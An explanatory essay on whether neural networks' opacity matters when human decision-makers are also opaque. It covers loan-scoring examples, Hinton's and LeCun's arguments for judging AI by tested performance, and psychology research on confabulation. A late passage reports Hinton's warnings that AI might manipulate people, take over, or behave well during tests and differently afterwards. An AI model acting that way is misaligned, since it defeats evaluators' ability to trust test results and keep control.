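# Does it matter that AI is a black box, if people are too?

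## What it means to call a decision-maker a black box

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe without understanding how it gets from one to the other. Such a system is also called opaque. In discussions of artificial intelligence, the term "black box" usually refers to neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots, image recognition and some of the systems firms use to screen patients, job applicants and borrowers. Critics hold that nobody should leave serious decisions to an opaque system. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the researchers who did most to develop neural networks, disagree. Hinton argues that people cannot explain how they themselves work either, and LeCun argues that tested reliability matters more than explanation. Whether they are right depends largely on what "opaque" and "explain" mean, and both words have several meanings.

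Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan and she wants to know why. She earns £30,000 a year, has worked for the same employer for eleven years, and missed several credit card payments two years ago. In one version, a bank officer reads her file, talks to her for twenty minutes and refuses. In the other, a neural network receives the same file as a row of numbers and returns a score below the bank's cut-off, and the bank's software sends her the refusal.

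### Training a neural network

A conventional loan program is a list of rules written by people, such as "refuse if income is below £25,000". The bank's engineers don't write such rules for a neural network. They start with records of past loans, each showing the borrower's details and whether they repaid, and proceed roughly as follows.

1. They set up layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum on through a fixed function, for instance one that turns every negative sum into zero. The weights start out random.
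2. They feed in the details of one past borrower. Out comes a number between 0 and 1, which is supposed to stand for the chance of repayment. At this stage it is worthless.
3. The training program compares that number with what happened. If the borrower repaid and the output was 0.3, the error is large.
4. For every weight, the program calculates how much the error would rise or fall if that weight went up by a tiny amount. Mathematicians call this collection of slopes the gradient. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller.
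5. The program repeats this over all the records, many times, until the error stops falling on a set of loans that the engineers kept out of the training.

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compared the weights to knobs that set how the output depends on the input, and wrote that a typical system of the time had hundreds of millions of them. Large language models now have hundreds of billions or more. A network for loan decisions can be far smaller, but even one with twenty inputs, two layers of 64 units and a single output has 5,569 adjustable numbers.

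The bank ends up with a file of those weights. One of them might be −0.42. It is used to calculate every applicant's score, and its effect on each score depends on the other weights and the applicant's other details. No entry in the file corresponds to "income too low". The engineers chose the data, the layers and the measure of error, but not the weights. Reading through the weights would not tell anyone why this woman scored 0.41 when the cut-off was 0.5.

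### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguishes three sources of opacity, and they need quite different remedies.

One kind of opacity is secrecy. A bank may know how it scores people and decline to tell them. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists the usual motives: firms want to protect trade secrets, they owe privacy to the other people in the data, and they fear that applicants who know the method will game it. A court or regulator can end this kind of opacity by ordering disclosure.

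A decision-maker can also be a black box because people lack the expertise to understand it. If the bank gave the woman its code and file of weights, she probably still wouldn't understand the decision, because most people cannot read code. The remedy is education, or an independent expert who reads the material for her.

A system can also be too complex for even experts to understand. The data scientist who built the network has the code, the weights and the technical training, but still cannot trace how this file led to this score in terms that mean anything to her. Burrell attributed this to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over a great many variables and the scale on which people reason. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, reads Burrell as holding that the demands of optimisation and human reasoning conflict. The training steps above support this,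 because they favour whatever combination of weights lowers the error, whether or not a person could follow it.

The bank officer can be opaque in all of these ways too. Head office may have told him to lend less in the applicant's part of town and to keep quiet about it. He may reason in terms she has never met, such as debt-service ratios. And his impression of her came from brain processes that no neuroscientist could trace. In practice, these sources of opacity also get confused, sometimes to the bank's advantage. A bank that says its algorithm is too complex to explain may be protecting a trade secret, and the model may be simple enough to print on one page.

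### Opaque to whom?

Burrell's sources already suggest that a system can be a black box to one person and not to another. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys (2009) built this into a definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. He wrote it for computer simulations, but it has since become a standard one for AI. A process is epistemically opaque to a knower X at a given time if X does not then know all of the process's epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether its result deserves belief. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

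How opaque a system is depends on who is trying to understand it and when. The loan network is opaque to the applicant because they have no access to it, they lack the technical skill, and it has no readable structure. The data scientist faces only the last of these problems, and research might make the same network less opaque to her next year. Humphreys thought that most simulations were essentially opaque to human beings, since the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce. Greif takes "essentially" to mean only that people have no realistic way to get past their limits, not that opacity is a fixed property of the machine.

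What counts as "relevant" also varies from person to person. In Humphreys's example of a mathematical proof, one reader regards a step as a necessary part of the justification and another finds it too trivial to count. Similarly, an auditor who suspects racial discrimination in loan decisions needs to know different things from an engineer hunting for a bug, so the network may be clear enough for one and opaque to the other. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that the usual accounts trace opacity to the limits of agents, and argues that some of it has another origin. The relative definition is still more useful for the applicant's case, because her complaint concerns what she and those acting for her can find out.

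Greif adds Florian Boge's distinction between not knowing how a model operates and not knowing what it represents. Suppose the engineers discover that the network marks down people who shop online at three in the morning. They now know something about how it operates, but they may still not know what this pattern tracks in the world, perhaps night shifts, insomnia or money trouble. They could follow every multiplication in the network and still not know this.

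### Four things "why?" can mean

The woman might be asking about the mechanism, or how the process ran from her file to the refusal. The literal answer would be a printout of several thousand multiplications and additions for the network, or an account of his neurons for the officer. Hardly any applicant wants either. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, a report by lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) argue that explanation in the legal sense is distinct from transparency. It doesn't require tracing bits through a machine, just as it doesn't require tracing signals through a brain. People who must repair a system, or predict how it will behave in unfamiliar cases, have better reason to ask for the mechanism.

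**The factors that made the difference.** More likely she wants to know what counted against her. US credit law gives refused applicants something like this, called "principal reasons". According to the official interpretation from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. For example, the lender can list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

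**What would have changed the outcome.** She may care less about the past than about her next application. Wachter and colleagues propose giving her a counterfactual explanation, which says what changes to the input values would have changed the result if everything else had stayed the same. Their example is an applicant with £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. Such an explanation describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant without revealing the model's internal workings.

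A toy calculation shows the difference between factors and counterfactuals, which is easy to miss. Suppose the bank uses a points sheet instead of the officer's judgement or a network. The sheet is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. The pass mark is 90. The woman gets 18 points for her payment record, 30 for income (one per £1,000) and 37 for her years in the job, 85 in all. Applicants who only just pass average 40, 35 and 15. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes one method that US regulators suggest for finding principal reasons, which is to look for the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that group. By this method the main reason is her payment record, which is 22 points short. But the easiest change that would have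 got her the loan is £5,000 more income. Both answers are true, and she needs to hear both to learn that her missed payments hurt her application most and how close she came to passing.

Even the counterfactual can mislead her. Barocas and colleagues point out that it rests on the assumption that she can change one fact without changing the others. If she moves to a new employer to earn the extra £5,000, her points for years in the job drop to zero and her total falls to 53. If she waits for a raise instead, she keeps gaining points for years of service, so a raise of less than £5,000 will be enough. The advice may also become useless if the bank replaces its model in the meantime.

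Finally, she may be asking for a **justification**, meaning reasons that would make the refusal acceptable, whether or not they caused it. Suppose the officer refused her because he disliked her accent, but wrote "income insufficient for amount requested". If her income really does fall short of the bank's published policy, the refusal has a sound justification, but the letter is still false as an account of why he refused her. It is a post-hoc explanation, given after the decision, and it is not faithful, because it does not name the factors that produced the result. An accurate explanation can also fail to justify a decision. A bank might accurately report that it refused her because of her postcode, and she might reply that a postcode is no reason to refuse anybody. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think that we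 should want justifications from algorithms too, in the kind of terms people ordinarily use to give each other reasons, and that the algorithms' inner architecture is mostly irrelevant.

### What the officer and the network can each supply

| What she may be asking for | The bank officer | The neural network |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism | No. Nobody can trace the brain processes behind his judgement. | In full as arithmetic, but not in a form that people can follow as reasoning. |
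| The factors that made the difference | He can name some at once. They may not be the real ones. | Not by itself. Engineers can estimate them by varying the inputs. |
| What would have changed the outcome | Only his own estimate. | Yes. Engineers can change an input and run the same model again. |
| A justification | Yes, and he can defend it when she objects. | No. The bank's staff have to supply one. |

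The network has the advantage in the middle rows because engineers can repeat its decision exactly. They can copy the woman's file, raise the income by £1,000 at a time and see when the score crosses the cut-off. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe the same procedure for a charge of discrimination, changing only the applicant's race to see whether the result changes. Nobody can do this with the officer, who remembers the woman and cannot assess her afresh with a different salary. Engineers can also use the procedure to test whether an explanation is faithful to the network's decision. If the explanation names income as the deciding factor, a modest change in income should move the score as the explanation implies, and engineers can count how often it does.

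These strengths depend on preparation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that an AI system does not automatically store information about its decisions, so somebody has to arrange beforehand for the bank to keep the woman's inputs and the version of the model that scored them. An officer can usually give some explanation afterwards without this preparation, although it may be inaccurate or influenced by social pressure. Leaving race out of the inputs also doesn't guarantee that the model ignores it, because a network can reconstruct race, age or income from data such as shopping records. Auditors need the information the bank left out to detect this.

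The "no" in the last row applies to a network that only scores loans. A bank could add a language model that writes a polite, plausible letter for every refusal. The woman would then have something that looks like the officer's answer, and the same doubt about whether it gives the real reasons for the decision.

The officer and the network look most alike in the first row. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, extends Humphreys' notion of opacity to the mind. People are often opaque to each other in this sense, and many of their own brain processes are opaque to them even when they can track the inputs and outputs. But this likeness may not extend to the other rows. The philosopher Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, argues that a machine could be as transparent as a person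 without being opaque in the same way. If he is right, a comparison of people and machines has to identify which kind of opacity they share, not just observe that both are black boxes.

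## What Hinton and LeCun argued

Hinton and LeCun both concluded that people should judge an AI system by how well it performs, whether or not anyone can explain it. They made their arguments in interviews, a conference debate and posts online, so neither spelled out every step. Their reasons differed, so an objection that weakens one argument may not weaken the other.

### Hinton's handwritten "2"

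In 2018 Hinton joined David Naylor, a physician and former president of the University of Toronto, in urging doctors to take neural networks seriously. They published companion articles in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which they had worked out in Naylor's kitchen, according to the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*. Hinton had personal reasons to care, as his first wife had died of ovarian cancer and his second wife was ill with another cancer. One of his complaints was that several radiologists measuring the same irregular tumour over several months may each do it slightly differently, while a computer would at least be consistent. These differences make real changes in the tumour hard to notice.

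When the black-box worry came up in the same interview, Hinton answered that it is no different with a human radiologist. He wrote a "2" and asked what made it a two. He said that people will list features if pushed, but that he could show them twos with none of those features. He concluded that everybody, radiologists included, routinely makes judgements without knowing exactly how or why.

Someone who says that a two has a rounded top, a slanting stroke and a flat base is not describing the rule people actually use to recognize one. The two on a digital clock has no curve or slant, and many handwritten twos end in a loop instead of a flat base, yet people read both at a glance. This is also why engineers train networks to read handwriting instead of writing rules for it.

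Hinton drew slightly more from the example than it supports. It is good evidence that nobody can state a general rule for recognizing twos, but people may still be able to say something true about why a particular scrawl looks like a two. A handwritten "2" may well look like a 7 when its bottom stroke is covered, so a person who says "I read it as a two because of the line at the bottom" has named something that made a difference. An engineer can run the same check on a digit-reading network by erasing the stroke and feeding in the image again.

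### Why he opposed an explanation rule

In an interview with *Wired* in December 2018, Hinton said that he was no expert on social policy, but that it would be a "complete disaster" if regulators insisted on explanations of how AI systems work. He argued that people can't explain how they do most things either, such as deciding whom to hire, and that they have to make up a story if asked for their reasons. He thought regulators should look at how a system performs instead.

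Together, the two interviews contain roughly this argument:

1. People cannot say how they make most of their judgements, whether they are reading a digit, reading a scan or choosing whom to hire.
2. When someone insists on reasons, they make up a story.
3. Society lets them make these judgements anyway, and goes by how well they do.
4. Neural networks are in the same position, because what they have learned has no simple explanation.
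5. If people and networks are alike in this respect, the same standard should apply to both.
6. So regulators should judge networks by their performance and should not require explanations.

Hinton did not state premise 5. That premise makes his argument a version of the double standard argument, which holds that it is inconsistent to demand more transparency from machines than from people.

Premise 2 also supports the conclusion without requiring that networks and people be treated consistently. A law that forces firms to give reasons is a bad law if those reasons are made up, because regulators would then collect false explanations that look like evidence. But this argument works only if explanations of networks are made up too, and engineers can check those explanations by rerunning the network, as in the loan example.

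Hinton defended premise 4 more fully on 31 May 2024, in an interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson. According to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), he described a yes-or-no question and a big data set in which 600,000 weak regularities suggest "yes" and 300,000 equally weak ones suggest "no". He said the answer is clearly yes, but the only way to explain it is to go into all 600,000.

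Suppose that the odds start out even and that each regularity independently shifts the log-odds, a standard measure of how strongly evidence favours one answer, by 0.0001. The regularities for "yes" add 60 and those for "no" subtract 30, leaving a total of 30, which corresponds to odds of about ten trillion to one. Removing any single regularity changes the total by only 0.0001, and removing a thousand of those for "yes" still leaves 29.9. The answer is almost certain even though no single regularity is the reason for it.

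Hinton called this an extreme case. A network that reads scans may come close to it, but a loan network with twenty inputs does not, because only twenty facts about an applicant can vary. Weak regularities can also fall into groups. If 200,000 of them all concerned missed payments, "missed payments" would be a short and fair answer. So premise 4 is strongest for images, sound and language, and weaker for decisions based on a short form, which include many of the decisions people most want explained.

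In the same interview he said that after some fifty years of trying, he still found it extremely hard to get a good theory of what neurons deep in a network do, because what each one contributes changes with every input. In the early days he had set up a computer mouse so that one button made a weight slightly smaller and another made it slightly bigger. Adjusting a network by hand this way was really difficult, and the training algorithm did it much better.

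This experience gives Hinton's view of premise 4 a good deal of weight, but he has less authority on the other premises. Premises 1 and 2 are claims about psychology. Premises 3 and 5 are about how institutions treat people and how they should treat them, which is close to social policy, a subject in which he claimed no expertise.

### From digits to job applicants

Premise 1 groups reading a digit with choosing an employee. The two are alike in one respect, since an interviewer who likes a candidate within a minute may know no more about why than a reader knows about how they recognise a two.

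The advice to judge a system by its performance is harder to follow in hiring than in reading digits or scans. Nearly everyone agrees on which handwritten digits are twos, so an engineer can check a network against thousands of labelled examples. Scans are harder to judge, but a biopsy or the course of the disease often shows what the radiologist should have seen. When an employer picks one of sixty applicants, the right choice depends on what the employer wants from the job, and people disagree about that. The employer also never finds out how the other fifty-nine would have done. Someone therefore has to choose a measure of a good employee before testing a hiring system, and can apply it only to the people the firm hired.

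The comparison is even harder to apply to criminal sentencing, because a sentence needs a kind of justification that recognizing a "2" does not. Officials can check a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, at least if the court releases the defendant. But no later event shows that four years was the right sentence and six would have been too many. The judge's reasons are a large part of what makes the sentence acceptable, and the defendant can contest them on appeal.

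Hinton could reply that judges make up their reasons like everyone else. Perhaps they do, but that would only make their reasons a less reliable account of what moved them. The reasons could still justify the sentence, just as the bank's policy could justify a refusal that had another cause, and an outsider could check whether they do. The example of recognizing a "2" shows that people can exercise a skill without knowing how they do it, but this is no reason to excuse an employer or a court from justifying how they treat people.

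### LeCun at the 2017 debate

LeCun had defended a similar conclusion a year earlier, on 7 December 2017, at a symposium in Long Beach, California, held by the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS). The symposium, whose proceedings are Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues (2017), *Interpretable Machine Learning*, included a debate on whether interpretability is necessary for machine learning. LeCun argued that it is not, against the stated view of his hosts. The organisers had written in the abstract, printed in NeurIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, that plain black-box models would not be enough to make self-driving cars safe, because engineers need ways to understand rare but serious mistakes. Two of the organisers, Rich Caruana and Patrice Simard, also appear as speakers in NeurIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017).

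*My NIPS write up*, by an attendee called datapythonista, links to a recording of the debate. The account below relies on written summaries by people who watched the debate, not the recording, so LeCun's exact words are uncertain.

According to these accounts, LeCun said that he would rather have good predictions than good interpretability, and he compared AI systems with medicines. Patients took aspirin long before researchers discovered how it worked, around 1970. He argued that testing is what matters in the end. Drug trials proceed in stages, including animal tests, and researchers stop a trial if too many patients die or if the drug is so successful that continuing is pointless. One summary on Twitter condensed this so much that it seemed to describe trials as trying things and hoping that not too many people die. A viewer of the debate later pointed out that LeCun had mentioned the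 stages and the stopping rules.

Caruana replied that people can find some faults in testing only when they can interpret the model, and gave the example of a model for pneumonia patients. LeCun conceded only that testers have to be careful.

At the same conference, Ali Rahimi of Google said in a prize lecture that machine learning had become alchemy, meaning that researchers were using methods they didn't understand (Synced, 2017). LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called this insulting and wrong. He agreed that the field needs more understanding. But he wrote that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He also thought that insisting on theory had already done damage. Researchers abandoned neural networks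 for more than ten years because there was no mathematical guarantee that training would converge, even though the networks worked well in practice.

This reply concerns the theory of training methods, not the reasons for a single decision. A mathematician could prove exactly when training converges and still be unable to explain a loan decision to the woman who applied. The history of the steam engine shows that a useful machine can come before its theory, but LeCun needs the comparison with drug trials to show when such a machine is safe enough to rely on.

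### Wings and lithium

He returned to the subject in a Twitter thread in February 2020. He granted that explanations can be useful and that causality matters for AI research. But he argued that people already trust their lives to things for which nobody has an intuitive causal explanation. His examples were the lift on an aeroplane's wing and the drug lithium.

One popular explanation of lift is that air moves faster over the top of the wing and that faster air has lower pressure. Another is that the wing pushes air down, so the air pushes the wing up. Both describe something real, but neither is complete, and the first is circular because the difference in pressure also speeds the air up. Aircraft designers don't have to resolve this. They use computers to find approximate solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and check the results in wind tunnels and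 test flights. Similarly, doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials have shown that it helps, although researchers have still not settled how it works.

LeCun's argument can be set out like this:

1. People rely on wings and on lithium, with lives at stake, although nobody has a complete and intuitive causal explanation of either.
2. They are right to do so, because both have done well in extensive tests.
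3. So people can reasonably trust something without such an explanation, provided the tests are good enough.
4. AI systems can go through tests that are good enough.
5. So AI systems do not in general need to come with such explanations, even where lives are at stake.

The two examples are less alike than they appear in the argument. The wing lacks only an explanation that people can grasp intuitively. Engineers have equations that describe the air, and they can use them to predict how a new wing shape will behave before anyone flies it. Doctors have no such equations for lithium and the brain, but they know how patients in the trials fared.

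A neural network is more like lithium than like the wing. It resembles the wing in that anyone who has the weights can calculate its output exactly, but these calculations describe the network, not the borrowers or tumours. The bank can't use them to check whether a score of 0.41 is right for this woman. It has to rely on whether past borrowers with similar scores repaid their loans, much as doctors rely on results from past patients. The comparison with lithium supports LeCun's argument less than one with the wing would. It also gives more reason to doubt premise 4, because a lithium tablet contains the same substance every time, whereas a bank may retrain its network next month.

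### If people could explain themselves

If a brain scanner could list every factor behind a person's decision and how much each one counted, Hinton's first premise, that people can't explain their judgements, would be false. A regulator could then ask for the same explanations from neural networks without being inconsistent. LeCun's argument would be unaffected, because the scanner wouldn't change whether a drug had passed its trials.

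If tests of AI systems turned out to be poor guides to how the systems behave in use, LeCun's argument would fail at premise 4. Hinton could still say that people and networks are equally unable to explain themselves, but he would have no good alternative to offer regulators.

LeCun has used both arguments. On 18 December 2023 he discussed explanation in healthcare with Eric Topol, the director of a medical research institute, at an online event run by Nabla, a health technology company. Cassan's *AI in Healthcare*, Nabla's summary of the event, quotes him as saying that human decisions are not completely explainable either and that explanations are "mostly rationalizations". He said passengers trust a cab driver's brain without an explanation of how it works. He also argued that much human skill is beyond explanation. If people could put all of it into words, engineers would already have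 built convincing driverless cars, and students could become doctors by reading books.

This is close to Hinton's first two premises. But LeCun again argued that testing and clinical trials should decide whether doctors use a system. He also suggested that the demand for explanations is mostly about what people will accept, which he considered more a sociological matter than a technical one. That may be true, but if a patient won't accept a diagnosis without reasons, doctors still have to give some or persuade the patient to do without them.

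Topol agreed that accuracy and benefit to patients come first, but he deplored the lack of solid evidence behind many of the AI products that the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, had already cleared. If he was right, many products on the market lacked the solid evidence that LeCun proposed to rely on instead of explanation. Not everyone on Hinton's side wanted trials as strict as those for drugs. Naylor told the University of Toronto in 2018 that the belief in randomised trials for everything could slow adoption. He said that most medical AI consists of diagnostic tests and predictive scores, which need careful validation but not the same type of testing.

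### What they have said since

In 2023 Hinton left Google and began warning publicly that AI might escape human control. In an interview that Fortune (2023) reported, he said firms should not scale their systems up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". Later that year he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he could see no path that guarantees safety and that AI systems might take over. In the transcript, which Marcus reproduces in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, Hinton still compares networks with brains, saying that once a network gets really complicated, we know no more about what is going on in it than in a person's brain. He says he and his colleagues designed only the learning algorithm, and likens this to designing the principle of evolution.

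This comparison had served to reassure doctors in 2018, but in 2023 it was part of a warning. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of Hinton's, agreed that nobody understands how the networks do what they do, but called this a serious problem because it makes them hard to debug and predict, unlike calculators and spreadsheets.

Hinton has continued to warn about AI. In April 2026, he told a conference in Geneva that if AI is a very fast car with no steering wheel, regulation has to provide the steering wheel (Okic, 2026, *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer*). He also said it was unclear whether humanity could coexist with superintelligent AI (Black Belt News Network, 2026).

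Hinton can say all this without withdrawing what he said about explanation, because a firm could learn from experiments whether a system stops when an operator tells it to, yet be unable to explain any of its answers. His main proposal still has to do with experiments. In an undated Web Summit interview, *Governments should force AI firms to run ‘lots of safety experiments’*, he calls for what the title describes, which fits his advice of 2018. In the 2024 interview, he still saw no reason to expect simple explanations where the evidence consists of very many weak regularities.

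Hinton's newer fears are in some tension with his old advice, however. He told *60 Minutes* that AI systems will be able to manipulate people. Such a system might also behave well during a test and differently afterwards, which would make its test performance a poor basis for regulation. In these interviews he doesn't say that regulators need explanations after all. He did take back a forecast about performance in 2024. He had predicted in 2016 that AI would be much better than clinicians at interpreting medical images by 2021, but he now thought it would take another five to ten years.

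LeCun doesn't share the fear of a takeover. Hinton told Thompson that the main difference between them is that he thinks AI is already intelligent, while LeCun thinks a cat is more intelligent. LeCun, by then executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, lectured at Brown University on 1 April 2026. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he regards large language models as essentially a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. He complained that firms are building systems that take actions although almost none can predict the consequences, and said that this might be dangerous. He wants to build "world models" instead, which predict the state of the world after a given action.

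LeCun was asking for systems that can predict the results of their own actions. He did not ask that people be able to follow how the systems make those predictions. A world model can be a large neural network, just as opaque as the language models he wants to replace. He objects to language models because they perform badly in the physical world, and he had said in 2017 that this kind of objection should count.

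## How well people can explain their own decisions

Hinton's argument starts from the claims that people cannot say how they make most of their judgements and that they make up a story when someone insists on reasons. Psychologists have been testing both claims for decades. Engineers can rerun a network's decision with one fact changed, but psychologists can't do that with a person, so they compare groups. They change one detail for a random half of the participants, compare the two halves' choices to see whether the detail mattered, and then ask people whether it influenced them. If it clearly swayed the group and everyone denies it, at least some of them are wrong about their own reasons.

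### Stockings, a detergent and a power saw

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments of this kind and added several of their own. They ran the best-known one in a shop, presented as a consumer survey. An interviewer showed 52 passers-by four pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality and why. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly whether it might have played a part, nearly everyone denied it.

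In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the share of students who gave the answers the pairs were meant to prompt, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

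People also made the opposite mistake and named influences that had made no difference. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw was running in the hall. They rated the film no lower than students who watched it without the noise did, yet 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would, rather than by observing the cause in their own minds. This accounts for both kinds of mistake, because the noise of a power saw seems a plausible reason to enjoy a film less, but being on the right doesn't seem a plausible reason to prefer a pair of stockings. It also implies that people will often be correct, since they will name the real cause when it is noticeable and plausible, even though they are only guessing. On this view, a bank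 officer who refuses a loan because of missed payments will probably say so. If he refuses it because the applicant's accent put him off, he will probably still cite the missed payments, and may believe they were the reason.

These experiments can't show how often people are wrong in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson said they had chosen situations in which they expected people to make mistakes. They added that they had chosen badly, since most of the details they expected to matter didn't, and many they expected to be harmless had an effect. So they were no better at predicting what caused other people's choices than those people were at reporting it.

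### Defending a choice they had not made

The stockings experiment shows that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but not which shoppers it influenced. A woman who picked the right-hand pair might have picked it anyway. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to identify individuals who give a false account of their own choices.

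Researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the choice. Three times out of the 15, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Excluding two people who saw how the trick worked, there were 354 swaps, and participants noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time. Including everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed something, the figure was no more than 26%. Participants with unlimited time to choose noticed more of the swaps, but it made no difference whether the two faces looked alike.

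The participants who noticed nothing usually explained a choice they had not made. Some praised a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde, so that feature cannot have been their reason. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false account of one's own reasons while sincerely believing it. Not all the explanations were false. A few people gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, such as her smile, when the woman in the photograph now in front of them looked solemn.

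The researchers also had raters compare explanations of real and swapped choices without knowing which were which. The raters found the two sets equally confident, detailed and emotional. If this holds outside the laboratory, an applicant cannot tell from an officer's manner whether the stated reasons are the real ones. The officer may not suspect anything either. Of the participants who had missed every swap, 84% said that they would have noticed if someone had played such a trick on them.

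Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were too polite or embarrassed to say so. They may instead have changed their minds when they saw the new photograph, and given true reasons for their new preference. But they would then have reversed a preference within seconds without realising it, and their reasons would still be a poor guide to what decided the original choice.

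A more serious limitation is that nothing depended on these choices. A recruiter who has spent an hour with a candidate will notice if someone else turns up on the first day of work. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most participants would have caught the swaps if asked to look for them. The experiment shows how easily people can give reasons for a choice without remembering it accurately, but it doesn't show how often professionals do this with decisions they care about.

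In the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux found some of the most dramatic confabulations in patients whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain to control severe epilepsy. After this surgery, the left half, which usually controls speech, no longer receives what the right half sees. The researchers showed a chicken's claw to the left half of one patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half, and asked him to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand, which the right half controls, chose a shovel. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

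The speaking half of his brain had not seen any snow. Gazzaniga concluded that the left half contains an "interpreter", a process that makes sense of a person's behaviour after the event. The case shows that a brain can immediately produce a fluent, sincere and false explanation when it has no access to the real cause. In an undamaged brain the two halves share what they see, so the case is weak evidence of how often this happens to other people.

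### Knowing how one decides without knowing what tipped the balance

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that many famous demonstrations of hidden influence tested people unfairly. They say a fair test should avoid pressuring people to give a respectable answer, ask about something that bears on the decision, ask during the decision or straight after it, and provide the same cues people had when they decided.

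Newell and Shanks argue that the stockings experiment fails because Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers about the wrong thing. Suppose a shopper looks at the stockings from left to right and uses the rule that she prefers each new pair if it is at least as good as the last. Since all four pairs are identical, she ends up with the one on the far right. She then says she chose it for its quality, and she is correct, because her rule was about quality. Position mattered only because it determined the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her with someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice. To show that the shoppers did not know how they were choosing, Nisbett and Wilson would have had to ask them whether they had compared the pairs one after another, which the researchers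 did not do.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article about the same experiment, makes a related objection. It argues that researchers have confused the psychological causes of a decision with the process of deciding. Looking inward could reveal only the process, so a mistake about the causes is not a failure of introspection.

These are good defences of introspection, but they don't help much with whether human deciders are black boxes to the people they decide about, because people can know a good deal about the process they are following without knowing what is swaying the result. Imagine an employer who interviews four equally good candidates in one day and follows the shopper's rule. He hires the fourth and sincerely reports that she was at least as good as the rest. The first candidate wants to know what made the difference. It was the order of the interviews, but she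 couldn't learn that from his explanation, which only describes how he compared the candidates.

Newell and Shanks also reject Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people explain their own behaviour no better than an onlooker could. They report that later studies have clearly found that people do explain it better than observers. The best evidence for this came out after Newell and Shanks wrote.

### When people do know their reasons

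In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between two rental homes 100 times. Each home had nine listed attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants said how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers then estimated the real weights from the choices alone. For example, if someone repeatedly chooses a smaller home to avoid traffic, then traffic matters more to her than size, even if she says otherwise.

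For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the weights she reported and the weights her choices revealed, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. It averaged 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. The average was 0.57 in a third study, where participants chose between real films, knowing they would have to watch one of the trailers. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. When the researchers left them out, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at saying how they had combined the attributes, for instance whether they had used a particular shortcut. Between 35% and 47% got this entirely right, compared with about 17% by guessing.

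To test whether an onlooker could do as well, the researchers showed other participants every choice that one of the original participants had made, and paid them according to how accurately they worked out the weights. The onlookers' average correlations were lower than the original participants', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So people seem to know something about their own choices that others cannot infer by watching. Experts had expected the original participants to do worse. Of 147 decision scientists who read a description of the homes experiment, only three predicted a correlation as high as 0.80, and the average prediction was 0.44.

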